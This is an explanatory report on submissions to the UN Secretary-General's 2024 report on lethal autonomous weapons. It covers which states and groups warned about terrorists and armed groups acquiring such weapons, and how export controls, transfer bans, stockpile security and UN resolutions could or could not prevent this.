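# Proposals to keep autonomous weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors in submissions to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report

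## What is the UN report on autonomous weapons, and what does it say about non-state actors?

In August 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (document A/79/88), a report on weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. Of its 179 pages, 160 reproduce replies from governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and civil-society groups. Much of the discussion is about whether states' armed forces could use such weapons lawfully and how much control a human should keep. A smaller part is about non-state actors, meaning any person or group not acting for a state, such as terrorists, criminal organisations and armed groups in civil wars. Some governments and campaigners warned that these actors could acquire autonomous weapons, but fewer asked for measures to prevent it.

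The UN's summary of the replies contains both warnings and proposals. Some proposals are for measures each state would take at home, such as guarding its stocks or licensing its exports, and others are for a clause in a treaty. The warnings and the different kinds of proposal often appear within a line or two of each other and are easy to confuse.

### Autonomous weapons, the CCW and the two tiers

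An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the ICRC's working definition, which some states used in their replies, but states have not agreed on a definition. They also disagree about the word "lethal" in the report's title. Several objected that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it.

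Autonomous weapons include more than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. In *What are LAWS?*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists several weapons with autonomous functions, including landmines, missile defences, sentry systems and loitering munitions, which are exploding drones that circle an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, since a fixed sequence of triggers can be enough. Several states wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive and run on deterministic algorithms. If the definition includes mines, non-state armed groups have had autonomous weapons for generations. The problem is newer and much narrower if the definition covers only systems that recognise targets with AI.

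The main forum for talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in November 2017, according to UNODA. Its 2023 mandate, as quoted by UNODA, was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument here is any agreed international text, so the parties left open whether the result would be binding. The Group was to report to a review conference, which in November 2026 extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

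Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would ban the autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. In their replies, states proposed banning, for example, weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or whose effects nobody can predict or limit. For the second tier, they suggested rules such as limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks.

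The test for the first tier is based on how a weapon behaves and what law-abiding forces could do with it, not on who might later acquire it. Even if an army uses a system that passes with perfect care, a militia could steal it or a corrupt officer could sell it. Safeguards against acquisition therefore have to be part of the second tier or stand beside both tiers, and the summary includes them in both places. Paragraph 82, on regulation, includes registration and tracking of the weapons, as well as safeguards against "misuse" and "diversion", the passing of a lawfully held or traded weapon to an unauthorised user or use. Paragraph 83, under "other issues", separately covers measures against proliferation, the spread of a weapon, its parts or the knowledge to make it.

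### From resolution 78/241 to the report

The UN General Assembly requested the report from Secretary-General Guterres in resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Austria introduced the resolution with 43 co-sponsors, and it was the Assembly's first on the subject, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Automated Decision Research is the research team of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

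The resolution mentions non-state actors once, in the preamble, which gives the General Assembly's reasons but contains no requests. There the Assembly expressed concern about the possible effects of autonomous weapons on global security and stability, including the risk of an arms race and of "lowering the threshold for conflict and proliferation, including to non-State actors". In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly asked for views on how to address the legal, ethical, humanitarian, technical and security problems of these weapons, and on the role of humans in decisions to use force. Those paragraphs do not mention terrorists or armed groups. In December 2024 the Assembly widened the preamble's phrase to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", and it kept the wider wording a year later, again only in the preamble.

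So the governments that replied had not been asked directly about non-state actors. If a government didn't mention them, that is weak evidence that it thought the risk was small.

The Office for Disarmament Affairs sent the request on 1 February 2024 to all member and observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It reproduced the views it received by 25 May in the report's annexes and promised to post later ones on its website. The report is dated 1 July, but Guterres released it on 6 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

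The annexes contain 75 replies: 43 from individual states, two from groups of states, one each from the European Union and the ICRC, and 28 from civil-society groups. Other sources give larger figures. Automated Decision Research counted 91 replies, including 58 from states, groups of states or bodies such as the EU. Of those 58, 49 came from individual states. Human Rights Watch used the same total and said the 58 replies represented more than 73 countries. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) gives figures of 73 states and 33 civil-society organisations.

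Part of the gap comes from the replies from Brazil, Chile, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Automated Decision Research summarised but which are missing from the annexes. A declaration by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which specifically raised the risk of diversion to criminals and terrorist groups, is also missing.

Sections II to VI of the report summarize only what states wrote, so a campaign group's proposal on terrorism could not appear there unless a government had also made the point. Section VII, less than two pages long, contains Guterres's own conclusions. Only the annexes show which government took which view.

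### The four passages on acquisition

Four paragraphs of the summary bear most directly on the subject, and only two of them, 42 and 85, name non-state actors at all.

| Paragraph | Content | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Concern about proliferation and non-state actors, "such as terrorist and criminal groups" | Stated concern |
| 43 | Export control regimes could address proliferation risks; no "undue restrictions" on transfers | Possible national measure, coordinated between states |
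| 83 | An instrument could include measures against proliferation and unauthorised use | Possible treaty provision |
| 85 | Preventing unauthorised access, "including of non-State actors" | Possible risk mitigation measure |

Paragraph 42 addresses proliferation to non-state actors in a single sentence. (The English text has "for" non-state actors, but it must mean "to", as in the resolution.) It does not say how a group might get an autonomous weapon, whether by theft, purchase or building one, or what to do about it. The examples do not include non-state armed groups, although "such as" indicates that the list is not exhaustive.

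In paragraph 43 of the report, at least one state thought that multilateral export control regimes could deal with the proliferation risks of emerging technologies. In these regimes, supplier states agree on the goods and technologies that each will license before they leave the country. The paragraph then says that there must be no undue restrictions on the transfer of technologies related to these weapons, but not how much restriction would be "undue". These aims can conflict because much of the relevant technology also has civilian uses, as Austria noted in its reply. A licensing rule strict enough to keep it from a militia's supplier may also keep it from a university or a foreign army. The paragraph is about proliferation in general, which includes proliferation to other states. Argentina made a more definite proposal in its reply, that states commit themselves to updating their export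 rules, including those for intangible technologies.

Paragraph 83 is the closest the summary comes to a treaty provision on the subject. It lists eight things that an instrument "could include", among them a preamble, a technical annex and regular reporting by states. The seventh is measures to prevent "the proliferation and unauthorized use" of the weapons, but the list does not specify what the measures would be or who would check them. Unauthorised use need not involve an outsider, since a soldier who launches a weapon against orders is also using it without authority.

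Paragraph 85 covers risk mitigation, the steps that people take while designing, storing and using a weapon to reduce failure, misuse or loss. Its eight suggestions include operator training, comprehensive testing and preventing unauthorised access. The last of these is the only proposed measure in the whole summary that mentions non-state actors. Unauthorised access means gaining possession or control of a weapon or its software without permission, by theft, capture or hacking, so the measure protects only weapons that somebody already holds. It does not cover a group that builds its own system from legally bought parts. The neighbouring paragraphs are also mild: mitigation should respect "national jurisdictions and capacities", and states could share their lessons voluntarily.

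### How many states is "several"?

The summary does not show how much support each of these points had. It uses the phrases "many States", "several States", "some States", plain "States" and "the view was expressed" without defining them or giving numbers. It does state that it is "without prejudice" to the states' individual positions.

One can test the phrases roughly against the count that Automated Decision Research made of the replies from states and groups of states.

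| Position | Phrase in the UN summary | Submissions in favour, of 58, as counted by Automated Decision Research |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of force | "Many States" | 36 |
| Negotiating a legally binding instrument | "Several States" | 35 |
| The CCW or its expert group as the right forum | "Many States" | 27 |
| A ban on systems that target people | "Several States" | 12 |

The campaign's categories don't exactly match the UN's, and its 58 submissions include some that the UN did not annex. But "several" seems to cover anything from about a dozen submissions to well over half of them. The report also used a weaker word for a position that 35 submissions supported than for one that 27 supported, so ranking proposals by these phrases would be a mistake.

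"The view was expressed" is even weaker evidence of support, because it is true if only one government expressed the view. Paragraph 43 uses only that phrase for the idea of using export control regimes. In paragraph 83, "several States" refers to the states that discussed what an instrument might contain, so each item on the list may have come from only one or two of them. Paragraph 85 says that measures "were suggested", without mentioning any states. The plain "States" in paragraph 42 is harder to interpret. It is unlikely to mean all states. In the next sentence, on use by the police, the drafters switched to "several States", which may mean they found the worry about terrorists and criminals more widespread, but this is only weak evidence. Support for any of these points may have been broad or thin, and the only way to find out is to read the states' replies.

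### The Secretary-General's conclusions

In section VII, Guterres called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and regulate all others. He called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He had held since 2018 that international law should ban such weapons, and had set the 2026 date in his New Agenda for Peace in 2023, as UNODA recounts. The conclusions therefore restate his existing position, now supported with the replies, and are poor evidence of what the governments had agreed on.

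Guterres's own conclusions in the report do not mention terrorists, criminal groups or armed groups. They also omit proliferation, diversion and export controls, although all three appear in the summary a few pages earlier. He mentioned security only in general terms, as one of the perspectives from which states recognised harmful effects, and based his argument on human control, accountability and the law of war. The treaty he wanted could still deal with acquisition, since a duty to "regulate all other types" could include rules on storage and transfer, but he did not ask for such rules.

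The Secretary-General encouraged the General Assembly to keep considering autonomous weapons and how they relate to other matters of peace and security. Human Rights Watch said that earlier discussions had overlooked several concerns, including proliferation, and argued that the Assembly would give them more attention than the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had.

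## Who raised the risk of terrorists and armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons, and what did they ask for?

Of the 43 individual states whose replies the United Nations annexed to the Secretary-General's report, 14 either warned that non-state actors could acquire autonomous weapons or proposed measures that would make this harder. Seven only warned, four proposed domestic measures, and three wanted an international instrument to address the problem. Among civil-society groups, about ten gave the same warning, and SafeGround, which works on weapons in Australia and the Pacific, came closest to making a specific request.

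The table sorts the states by their furthest-reaching request. A general call for a treaty doesn't count as a request about acquisition, because many states that wanted one gave other reasons, such as human control.

| Kind of statement | State | What it feared or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Concern only | Honduras | Armed groups tampering with systems |
| Concern only | Moldova | "proliferation risks, also to non-State armed groups" |
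| Concern only | New Zealand | Weapons that will "sooner or later, be obtained by non-State armed groups" |
| Concern only | Pakistan | An arms race that raises the risk of spread to non-state actors |
| Concern only | Serbia | Possession by "violent non-State actors and criminal and terrorist groups" |
| Concern only | Sierra Leone | Trade and transfer to criminal networks, terrorists and armed groups |
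| Concern only | Sri Lanka | "access by non-State actors" |
| National or technical measure | Argentina | Updated export rules, including for intangible technology |
| National or technical measure | Austria | Safety measures that cover proliferation risks |
| National or technical measure | France | Safeguards against misuse and diversion |
| National or technical measure | Russia | Protection against unauthorised access; keeping systems from non-state actors |
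| Provision in an instrument | Costa Rica | An instrument that draws on the Arms Trade Treaty |
| Provision in an instrument | Fiji | A treaty with rules against proliferation and unauthorised use |
| Provision in an instrument | Philippines | A new CCW protocol to address threats including "possible acquisition by armed non-State actors" |

On a more generous reading, Argentina and Moldova could be placed lower in the table. Argentina wanted a commitment on export rules, which states could make in a treaty. Moldova called for international and national mechanisms to monitor illegal development and military use. These might detect an armed group's workshop, although Moldova did not make that connection.

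Australia may be a fifteenth state that raised the risk. The UN printed only the headings of Australia's submission, and one of them, "Proliferation risks", could refer to armed groups or other states. Switzerland listed proliferation and export control among the aspects of military AI that need attention, and Singapore wanted AI systems built to withstand malicious actors. The table omits both countries because neither discussed non-state actors acquiring a weapon.

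### What the states feared

Sierra Leone raised the risk of armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons by reproducing in its reply the communiqué of a conference that the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) held in Freetown in April 2024. Participants feared that these weapons would become easy to copy, and that sellers would then pass them to "transnational criminal networks, terrorists, and other non-state armed groups". They also recalled that weak international regulation of the arms traffic had already worsened armed conflict and terrorism in the region.

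Other states worried that outsiders could interfere with weapons an army still owns. Honduras raised the risk of tampering by armed groups, and Serbia called hacking "a real possibility". Costa Rica also wrote about hacking, drug trafficking and control over territory. Fiji feared criminal use.

Pakistan argued that if some states develop autonomous weapons, others will feel compelled to follow, and the resulting arms race will increase the risk of the weapons spreading to non-state actors. Sri Lanka thought the technology was relatively easy to acquire, but gave this as a reason states would race each other. Serbia said one person could launch a swarm of single-use drones capable of causing mass casualties.

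New Zealand made the firmest prediction, calling it "almost certain" that autonomous weapons would proliferate and that armed groups would eventually obtain them for use in war, terrorism or crime. It gave no timescale or evidence.

There is also little evidence in the other submissions. Moldova cited a report to the UN Security Council, which said autonomous weapons had attacked people in Libya's civil war in 2020, as proof that military use was growing. It did not claim that a militia had acquired one. The warnings therefore record what governments feared, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely terrorists or armed groups are to acquire these weapons.

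### Warnings without a matching request

Of the seven states that only warned of the risk, all but Honduras asked in their replies for new international rules of some kind. Several gave the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups as one reason, but none said which rule would stop it.

Pakistan is the clearest case because it drafted core elements of a new CCW protocol. Its text would ban states from acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that work without human control or cannot comply with the law of war. For every other autonomous weapon, Pakistan proposed six restrictions, covering targets, human intervention, the area and duration of operations, the number of engagements, changes to targeting parameters and supervision. All six concern how the weapon is used, and none requires states to guard their stocks or check their buyers. Pakistan also suggested a technical annex with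 "other risk reduction measures", which could include such rules, but it did not specify the measures.

New Zealand likewise wanted binding prohibitions and regulations, with voluntary guidelines in the meantime, to promote human control and compliance with the law of war. Serbia wanted states to monitor and strictly regulate the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. Its stated reasons were the loss of human judgement and of clear responsibility, though monitoring production could also reveal missing weapons.

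Of the seven states that only warned about acquisition, Sierra Leone came closest to requesting a measure against it. It called for West African frameworks for the "procurement, transfer, and deployment" of autonomous weapons, which could include checks on who receives them. The ECOWAS communiqué, however, contains only a general commitment to a binding instrument. If the regional frameworks count as a measure against acquisition, the number of states that only warned falls to six.

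### Measures for states to take at home

Russia made the most direct request about non-state actors, although it opposes new rules. Its reply to the United Nations listed nine ways to minimise the risks of autonomous weapons, including "maximum protection against unauthorized access" and preventing the systems from "falling into the hands of non-State actors", who could use them illegally. Paragraph 85 of the UN summary contains a similar suggestion, which may well have come from Russia.

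Russia did not explain how states should keep the weapons from these groups. It also saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide the forms of human control. Its definition covers fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which, read literally, could exclude loitering munitions. These are small and relatively easy to move, so they are among the autonomous weapons an armed group could most plausibly use.

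The other three proposals concern the weapon's movement or design. Argentina proposed updating export rules to cover software and know-how as well as hardware. France asked for safeguards against misuse and diversion, which would include diversion to a militia. Austria asked for safety measures that take proliferation risks into account. It also warned that the weapons could spread to armed groups, as did the chair's summary of the conference it hosted in Vienna in April 2024.

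### Proposals for an international instrument

Fiji wanted a treaty with rules against proliferation and unauthorised use. Paragraph 83 of the summary includes the same two kinds of rules, and the idea may have come largely from Fiji. Costa Rica suggested using the Arms Trade Treaty, which has regulated international transfers of conventional weapons since 2014, as a model.

The Philippines considered the CCW the right framework for dealing with threats that include armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. It wanted a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations, including rules on registering and tracking these weapons. It also wanted states with trade controls and members of the export control regimes to agree on a working definition of autonomous weapons and then narrow down what to control, which could include algorithms that identify targets for offensive weapons. Paragraph 43 of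 the summary, on export control regimes, may also draw on this part of the reply.

The Philippines is therefore the only state in the table that clearly asked for both an instrument and national controls with non-state actors in mind, but it did not draft a clause on acquisition. It named the threat when explaining why a protocol was needed, but its list of regulations doesn't mention armed groups.

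### The Red Cross ban on transfer "to anyone"

The ICRC proposed treaty language that would cover terrorists and armed groups, although its annexed reply did not mention them. It wanted to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand and foresee how they will function or limit their effects. The second is weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC would prohibit states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or using either kind, and from transferring it "directly or indirectly to anyone".

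"Anyone" includes militias as well as other governments, so the drafters wouldn't need to agree on who counts as a terrorist, which governments often dispute. "Indirectly" covers sales through a middleman. The ban on stockpiling may matter just as much, since weapons that aren't stockpiled can't be stolen from a stockpile. Kiribati endorsed the ICRC's wording in its reply. Kiribati is not in the table because it did not raise the risk itself, but its position would restrict supply to non-state actors more than most of the positions in the table.

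This wording applies only to the prohibited weapons. The ICRC would still allow a predictable system that attacks targets such as tanks or radar stations, subject to restrictions on its targets, location, duration and number of engagements. It proposed no transfer rule for those systems, so a state could sell one to an armed group without breaking the ICRC's text, although other law might forbid the sale.

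If users cannot supervise and deactivate a permitted system, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose. This restriction is meant to protect civilians, but it might also make the weapon harder to reuse for an armed group that recovered it from a battlefield.

### What civil-society groups wrote

At least 15 of the 28 civil-society submissions did not discuss non-state actors acquiring autonomous weapons.

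SafeGround asked governments to specifically consider how regulation could address "proliferation to non-state actors", along with dual-use technology and environmental harm, but it did not propose a rule for doing so. It feared that groups in its region would use autonomous weapons for drug trafficking, illegal fishing and political unrest, and it pointed out that many small Pacific island states have no military or only small peacekeeping forces.

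Eight other submissions warned explicitly about non-state actors. They disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive:

- The Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote that more non-state actors were already able and willing to develop and deploy increasingly autonomous capabilities, because much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses.
- Project Ploughshares, a Canadian research institute, expected the weapons to become readily available to armed groups soon after many states had them, unless states agreed on rules.
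- The Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, from Pakistan, thought non-state actors would be able to build them eventually, if not in the near future.

Human Rights Watch, the Civil Affairs Institute and the InterAgency Institute each gave the matter a sentence or less.

SEHLAC, a Latin American and Caribbean network, described in most detail how non-state actors could use autonomous weapons. It argued that the weapons would make contract killings cheaper and harder to trace, help traffickers guard drug laboratories and routes, and let gang wars spread to new areas. It called for a general ban on systems that select and attack targets without significant human intervention. Protection, a French organisation that works on the Middle East and North Africa, made a similar argument. It wrote that armed groups in the region had easily obtained weapons technology, as in Yemen, and had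 threatened international shipping. It argued that the world would be spared the danger if nobody had autonomous weapons in the first place.

That argument is convincing if armed groups would have to get their weapons from states. It is weaker if the Geneva Centre is right that they can build their own, because a treaty among states doesn't remove commercial drones or software from the market.

Two submissions were vaguer. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the governance of emerging technology, wrote only that the weapons could proliferate "in the wrong hands". A group of Paraguayan organisations cited the growth of organised crime and violent paramilitary groups as a reason these technologies are especially risky in some poorer countries.

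Several of the best-known campaigners, including Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International, PAX and Article 36, did not mention this risk. They focused on human control, dignity and the targeting of people. The Arms Control Association quoted the General Assembly's concern about proliferation but stopped just before the words "including to non-State actors", and then wrote mainly about nuclear risk.

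Warnings about armed groups and proposals that would affect those groups did not always come from the same organisation. Human Rights Watch warned that autonomous weapons could reach non-state actors with no regard for the law, but the ban outlined in its annexed reply covers development, production and use and does not mention transfer. Amnesty did not raise the risk but wanted to ban trade in systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

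### Does the concern depend on region or military strength?

States from every region except North America are in the table.

| Region | Individual states with annexed replies | States in the first table |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 1 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 10 | 3 |
| Europe, including Russia | 18 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Pacific | 4 | 2 |

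The shares are highest in Latin America and the Pacific, but they are based on only six and four states respectively. If Honduras had left out its remark about tampering, Latin America's share would have fallen from a half to a third. The African figure is also misleading, because Sierra Leone submitted the Freetown communiqué as the agreed position of the ECOWAS members, so its one reply represents the concern of a whole region. The Caribbean Community's declaration is not in the annexes, so it is not counted.

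The difference is sharper between NATO members and other states. Of the 14 NATO members among the 43 states, only France is in the first table, compared with 13 of the other 29 states. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't show that NATO members were unconcerned. Their replies were not fully independent, as Norway referred to a working paper it had written with Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. Some replies were also summaries. The United States did not mention non-state actors in its annexed text, but it thanked the Secretary-General for posting a longer version online.

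Most of the strongest military powers are also missing from the table. Klare and Liang named China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided. Of these seven, only Russia is in the table. The three states that wanted an instrument to address acquisition, Costa Rica, Fiji and the Philippines, are much weaker militarily, and Costa Rica has no army.

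Three states are too few to show that weak states want treaty rules against armed groups while strong states prefer to guard their own weapons. The pattern could also reflect what these governments think about treaties in general, and it has exceptions. Argentina proposed a national measure here, although Automated Decision Research lists it as a supporter of a legally binding instrument.

Experience of armed groups may explain who raised the risk better than military strength does. Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, the three Asian states in the table, have all fought long internal wars, and the ECOWAS conference referred to its region's history of conflict and terrorism. But New Zealand, which has no comparable recent experience, made the firmest prediction.

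## What would the proposed safeguards require, and would they work?

Most of the states that asked for safeguards named an aim, such as preventing diversion, but did not say who would have to do what. A ban on transfers, export licensing, stockpile security, and criminal law could serve these aims, and states already use all four for other weapons. These measures would probably make autonomous weapons harder to buy or steal. They would do little to stop a government from arming a militia, and even less to stop a group from assembling its own weapon from civilian parts.

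### Who would have to do what

A ban on transfers would require governments not to supply the weapons and to stop companies and people under their jurisdiction from supplying them. The ban could cover every recipient, as in the ICRC's proposal, or only non-state actors.

Export licensing is more flexible. A company must apply for a permit to ship a listed item abroad, and officials check the buyer and the likely use before deciding. The system depends on an up-to-date list and honest paperwork from the buyer. Argentina's proposal to update export rules falls into this category.

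Securing stocks is mainly a job for armed forces and manufacturers, who have to count the weapons, guard them and vet the people with access. Digital security means restricting who can activate a weapon or change its software, so that a stolen weapon is hard to use. The protection against unauthorised access that Russia calls for would require both secure stocks and digital security.

Criminal law safeguards would require parliaments to make it an offence to build, hold or supply autonomous weapons without authority, and police, customs officers and prosecutors would have to enforce the law. Fiji's proposed rules against unauthorised use would probably depend on such offences.

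### Resolution 1540, which uses all four

The closest precedent is *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Paragraph 1 bans states from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons. Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using them, and against helping or financing anyone who tries. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for the weapons and related materials, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports, including by checking end users.

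The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duties bind all UN members without requiring them to ratify a treaty. But Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether its monitoring committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide. The Council set up that committee for no more than two years. It has since extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

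Resolution 1540 covers very few autonomous weapons. It applies to unmanned systems only if they can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". It covers a drone built to spread nerve agent, but not one that finds and bombs a truck. The Security Council could adopt a similar resolution on autonomous weapons, though any of its five permanent members could veto it.

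The model would also be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to nuclear ones. A ban on possessing nuclear weapons is simple to state because hardly anyone outside a government has a lawful reason to own one. But cameras, small motors and image-recognition software are in everyday use, so a law against possessing them would be absurd. Legislators would instead have to define the finished weapon or the intent to build one.

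### Resolution 2370, which mentions drones

*Resolution 2370 (2017)* aims to keep weapons in general from terrorists. Egypt submitted the draft, according to the meeting record (UN Security Council, 2017). In the preamble, which creates no duties, the Council condemned the flow of weapons, including "unmanned aircraft systems (UASs) and their components", to and between Islamic State, Al-Qaida, illegal armed groups and criminals.

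In paragraph 1 the Council restated a binding duty from resolution 1373 of 2001: states must not support people or groups involved in terrorist acts, and must eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. This duty applies to weapons of any kind, so it would include autonomous ones. The practical measures are narrower. In paragraph 6 the Council "urges" states to secure their stockpiles and to mark and trace weapons, but only small arms and light weapons, so an army could follow that paragraph fully and still leave its loitering munitions unsecured.

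The resolution also leaves a gap for armed groups that are not terrorists, or that only some governments regard as terrorists. States have since added the Delhi Declaration of 2022, on terrorists' use of new technologies, and the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles of 2023, on drones, but neither is a treaty.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) sets licensing rules for the states that have joined it. Three articles matter most here:

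- Article 6 forbids a transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. It also forbids one if the state knows that the weapons would serve to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.
- Article 7 covers exports that Article 6 does not forbid. The exporting state must assess several risks, including use in terrorism or transnational organised crime, and refuse if it finds an "overriding risk" even after considering safeguards.
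- Article 11 requires states involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. They might examine the companies involved, ask for more documents or refuse the export.

None of these articles bans sales to non-state actors as such. UN Tribune's *Campaign Against ISIS Exposes Major Gap in Arms Trade Treaty* pointed this out when the United States, several European countries, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had supplied weapons to groups in Syria and Iraq or said they would.

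The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft, attack helicopters and missiles. For most of them, states' definitions must be at least as broad as those in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme. The Register now lists unmanned combat aircraft, and some parties have included uncrewed systems in their treaty reports. However, Article 5 bases this minimum on the Register's wording in 2014, when the treaty entered into force, so later additions don't automatically bind anyone. In *Firing Blanks*, Alley (2014) noted that the Register left out unmanned ground vehicles.

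Article 4 of the treaty covers parts, but only if the exporter ships them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a listed weapon. Article 11 does not mention parts. The treaty also does not mention software, which may be the component that makes a drone autonomous.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, fills some of these gaps. Its participants agree on lists but apply them "through their national policies", according to its *Initial Elements*. They have also committed to preventing terrorist groups and individual terrorists from acquiring conventional arms and dual-use technology. The lists cover software as well as hardware. Britain, for example, copies updates on "dual-use goods, software and technology" into its own law, as the UK government's *NTE 2025/13 the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows. The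 lists include military drones and civilian drones above certain performance levels. Most hobby drones fall below those levels.

The regime's weak point is that updating its control lists requires consensus. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. France, Germany and at least five other EU members have responded with national lists, which may differ from one another. Participating states still agreed some updates in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China, which makes most of the world's civilian drones, does not participate in the regime.

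| Rule | Who must follow it | Armed drones | Software | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Only if specially designed for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Only if related to those weapons | Only if related to those weapons |
| Resolution 2370 | All UN members, but most measures are only urged | In the preamble, and within the general duty not to arm terrorists | Not mentioned | Drone parts in the preamble only |
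| Arms Trade Treaty | States that have joined | Combat drones, though the minimum is unclear | Not mentioned | Only in a form that allows assembly |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Participating states, through national law | Military drones and some civilian ones | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed |

### Why there is no global ban on arming non-state actors

States have tried several times to ban arms transfers to non-state actors. Paul Holtom's 2012 paper *Prohibiting Arms Transfers to Non-State Actors and the Arms Trade Treaty*, written as states prepared to negotiate the treaty, traces the failures. In 1998 Canada proposed a convention against supplying military small arms to non-state actors. Several governments and campaign groups opposed it because armed resistance might be the only option against a repressive regime.

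The proposed ban came up again at a UN conference on small arms in 2001. John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, rejected it, saying it would rule out helping a group "defending itself from a genocidal government". African states dropped their demand for the ban only in the early hours of 21 July, the day after the conference was due to end. During preparations for the Arms Trade Treaty, the African Group, the Caribbean Community, ECOWAS and 14 other states raised the issue again, but the chair left it out of his draft.

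Besides the moral objection, Holtom noted that "non-state actor" is hard to define. Private security firms and arms companies are non-state actors too, and many governments are willing to let them buy weapons. Governments also disagree about which authorities are states, as with Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan. Canada proposed defining state actors and treating everyone else as non-state, but this would not have settled the disputed cases.

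Two African treaties ban arms transfers to non-state actors. The ECOWAS convention on small arms, in force since 2009, bans them unless the importing member explicitly authorises them. The Kinshasa Convention of 2010, for Central Africa, bans transfers to non-state armed groups and defines the term. Both treaties cover only small arms and light weapons, but the West African governments that raised the danger of autonomous weapons in 2024 could extend the ECOWAS ban to cover those weapons.

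### One militia, three routes

Suppose a militia wants loitering munitions that can find and attack vehicles without an operator. It could get them from a friendly government, take them from an army, or assemble them from civilian parts and software.

| Mechanism | Supply by a state sponsor | Theft or capture from an army | Assembly from civilian parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfer | Forbids it, if the sponsor obeys | Forbids resale, not theft | Little effect |
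| Export licensing | Limits what others sell to the sponsor | Can keep weapons from careless armies | Catches listed items only |
| Secure stocks | No effect | The main protection | No effect |
| Criminal law | Can reach smugglers, rarely officials | Can punish corrupt soldiers and buyers | Works where the state is in control |

A state sponsor is the hardest supplier to restrain by law, because it would have to enforce the rules against itself. A ban would still make the supply illegal and give other governments grounds for sanctions. Licensing helps more if the sponsor has to import the weapons, since the original exporter can refuse to sell or forbid resale. But that check can fail. According to Holtom, forces fighting Muammar Gaddafi in Libya's 2011 civil war used ammunition that Switzerland had sold to Qatar. Qatar denied supplying them.

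Secure storage matters most if the militia steals the munitions. Studies that Holtom cited found that armed groups relied heavily on sources inside their own countries, particularly poorly guarded government stocks. Most of that evidence concerns older and simpler weapons, but an autonomous munition would not obviously be safer in the same depot. Guards and inventories don't help once soldiers abandon a weapon on the battlefield. A digital lock or a self-destruct mechanism would matter more in that case, but none of the four existing rules requires either for autonomous weapons.

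Safeguards against governments transferring weapons or armies losing them do not cover a weapon that a militia assembles itself. Licensing can stop specialised components at a border, but not ordinary parts or downloaded software. Criminal law applies in principle, but the state may not control the area where the militia has its workshop.

In paragraph 11 of Resolution 2370, the Security Council recalled that states must promote "enhanced vigilance" by businesses that make, sell or store explosives and bomb components, to keep these from Islamic State, Al-Qaida and their associates. A similar duty for drone sellers might expose suspicious bulk orders, but it would be less useful against small purchases or software that anyone can copy.

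### What armed groups use now

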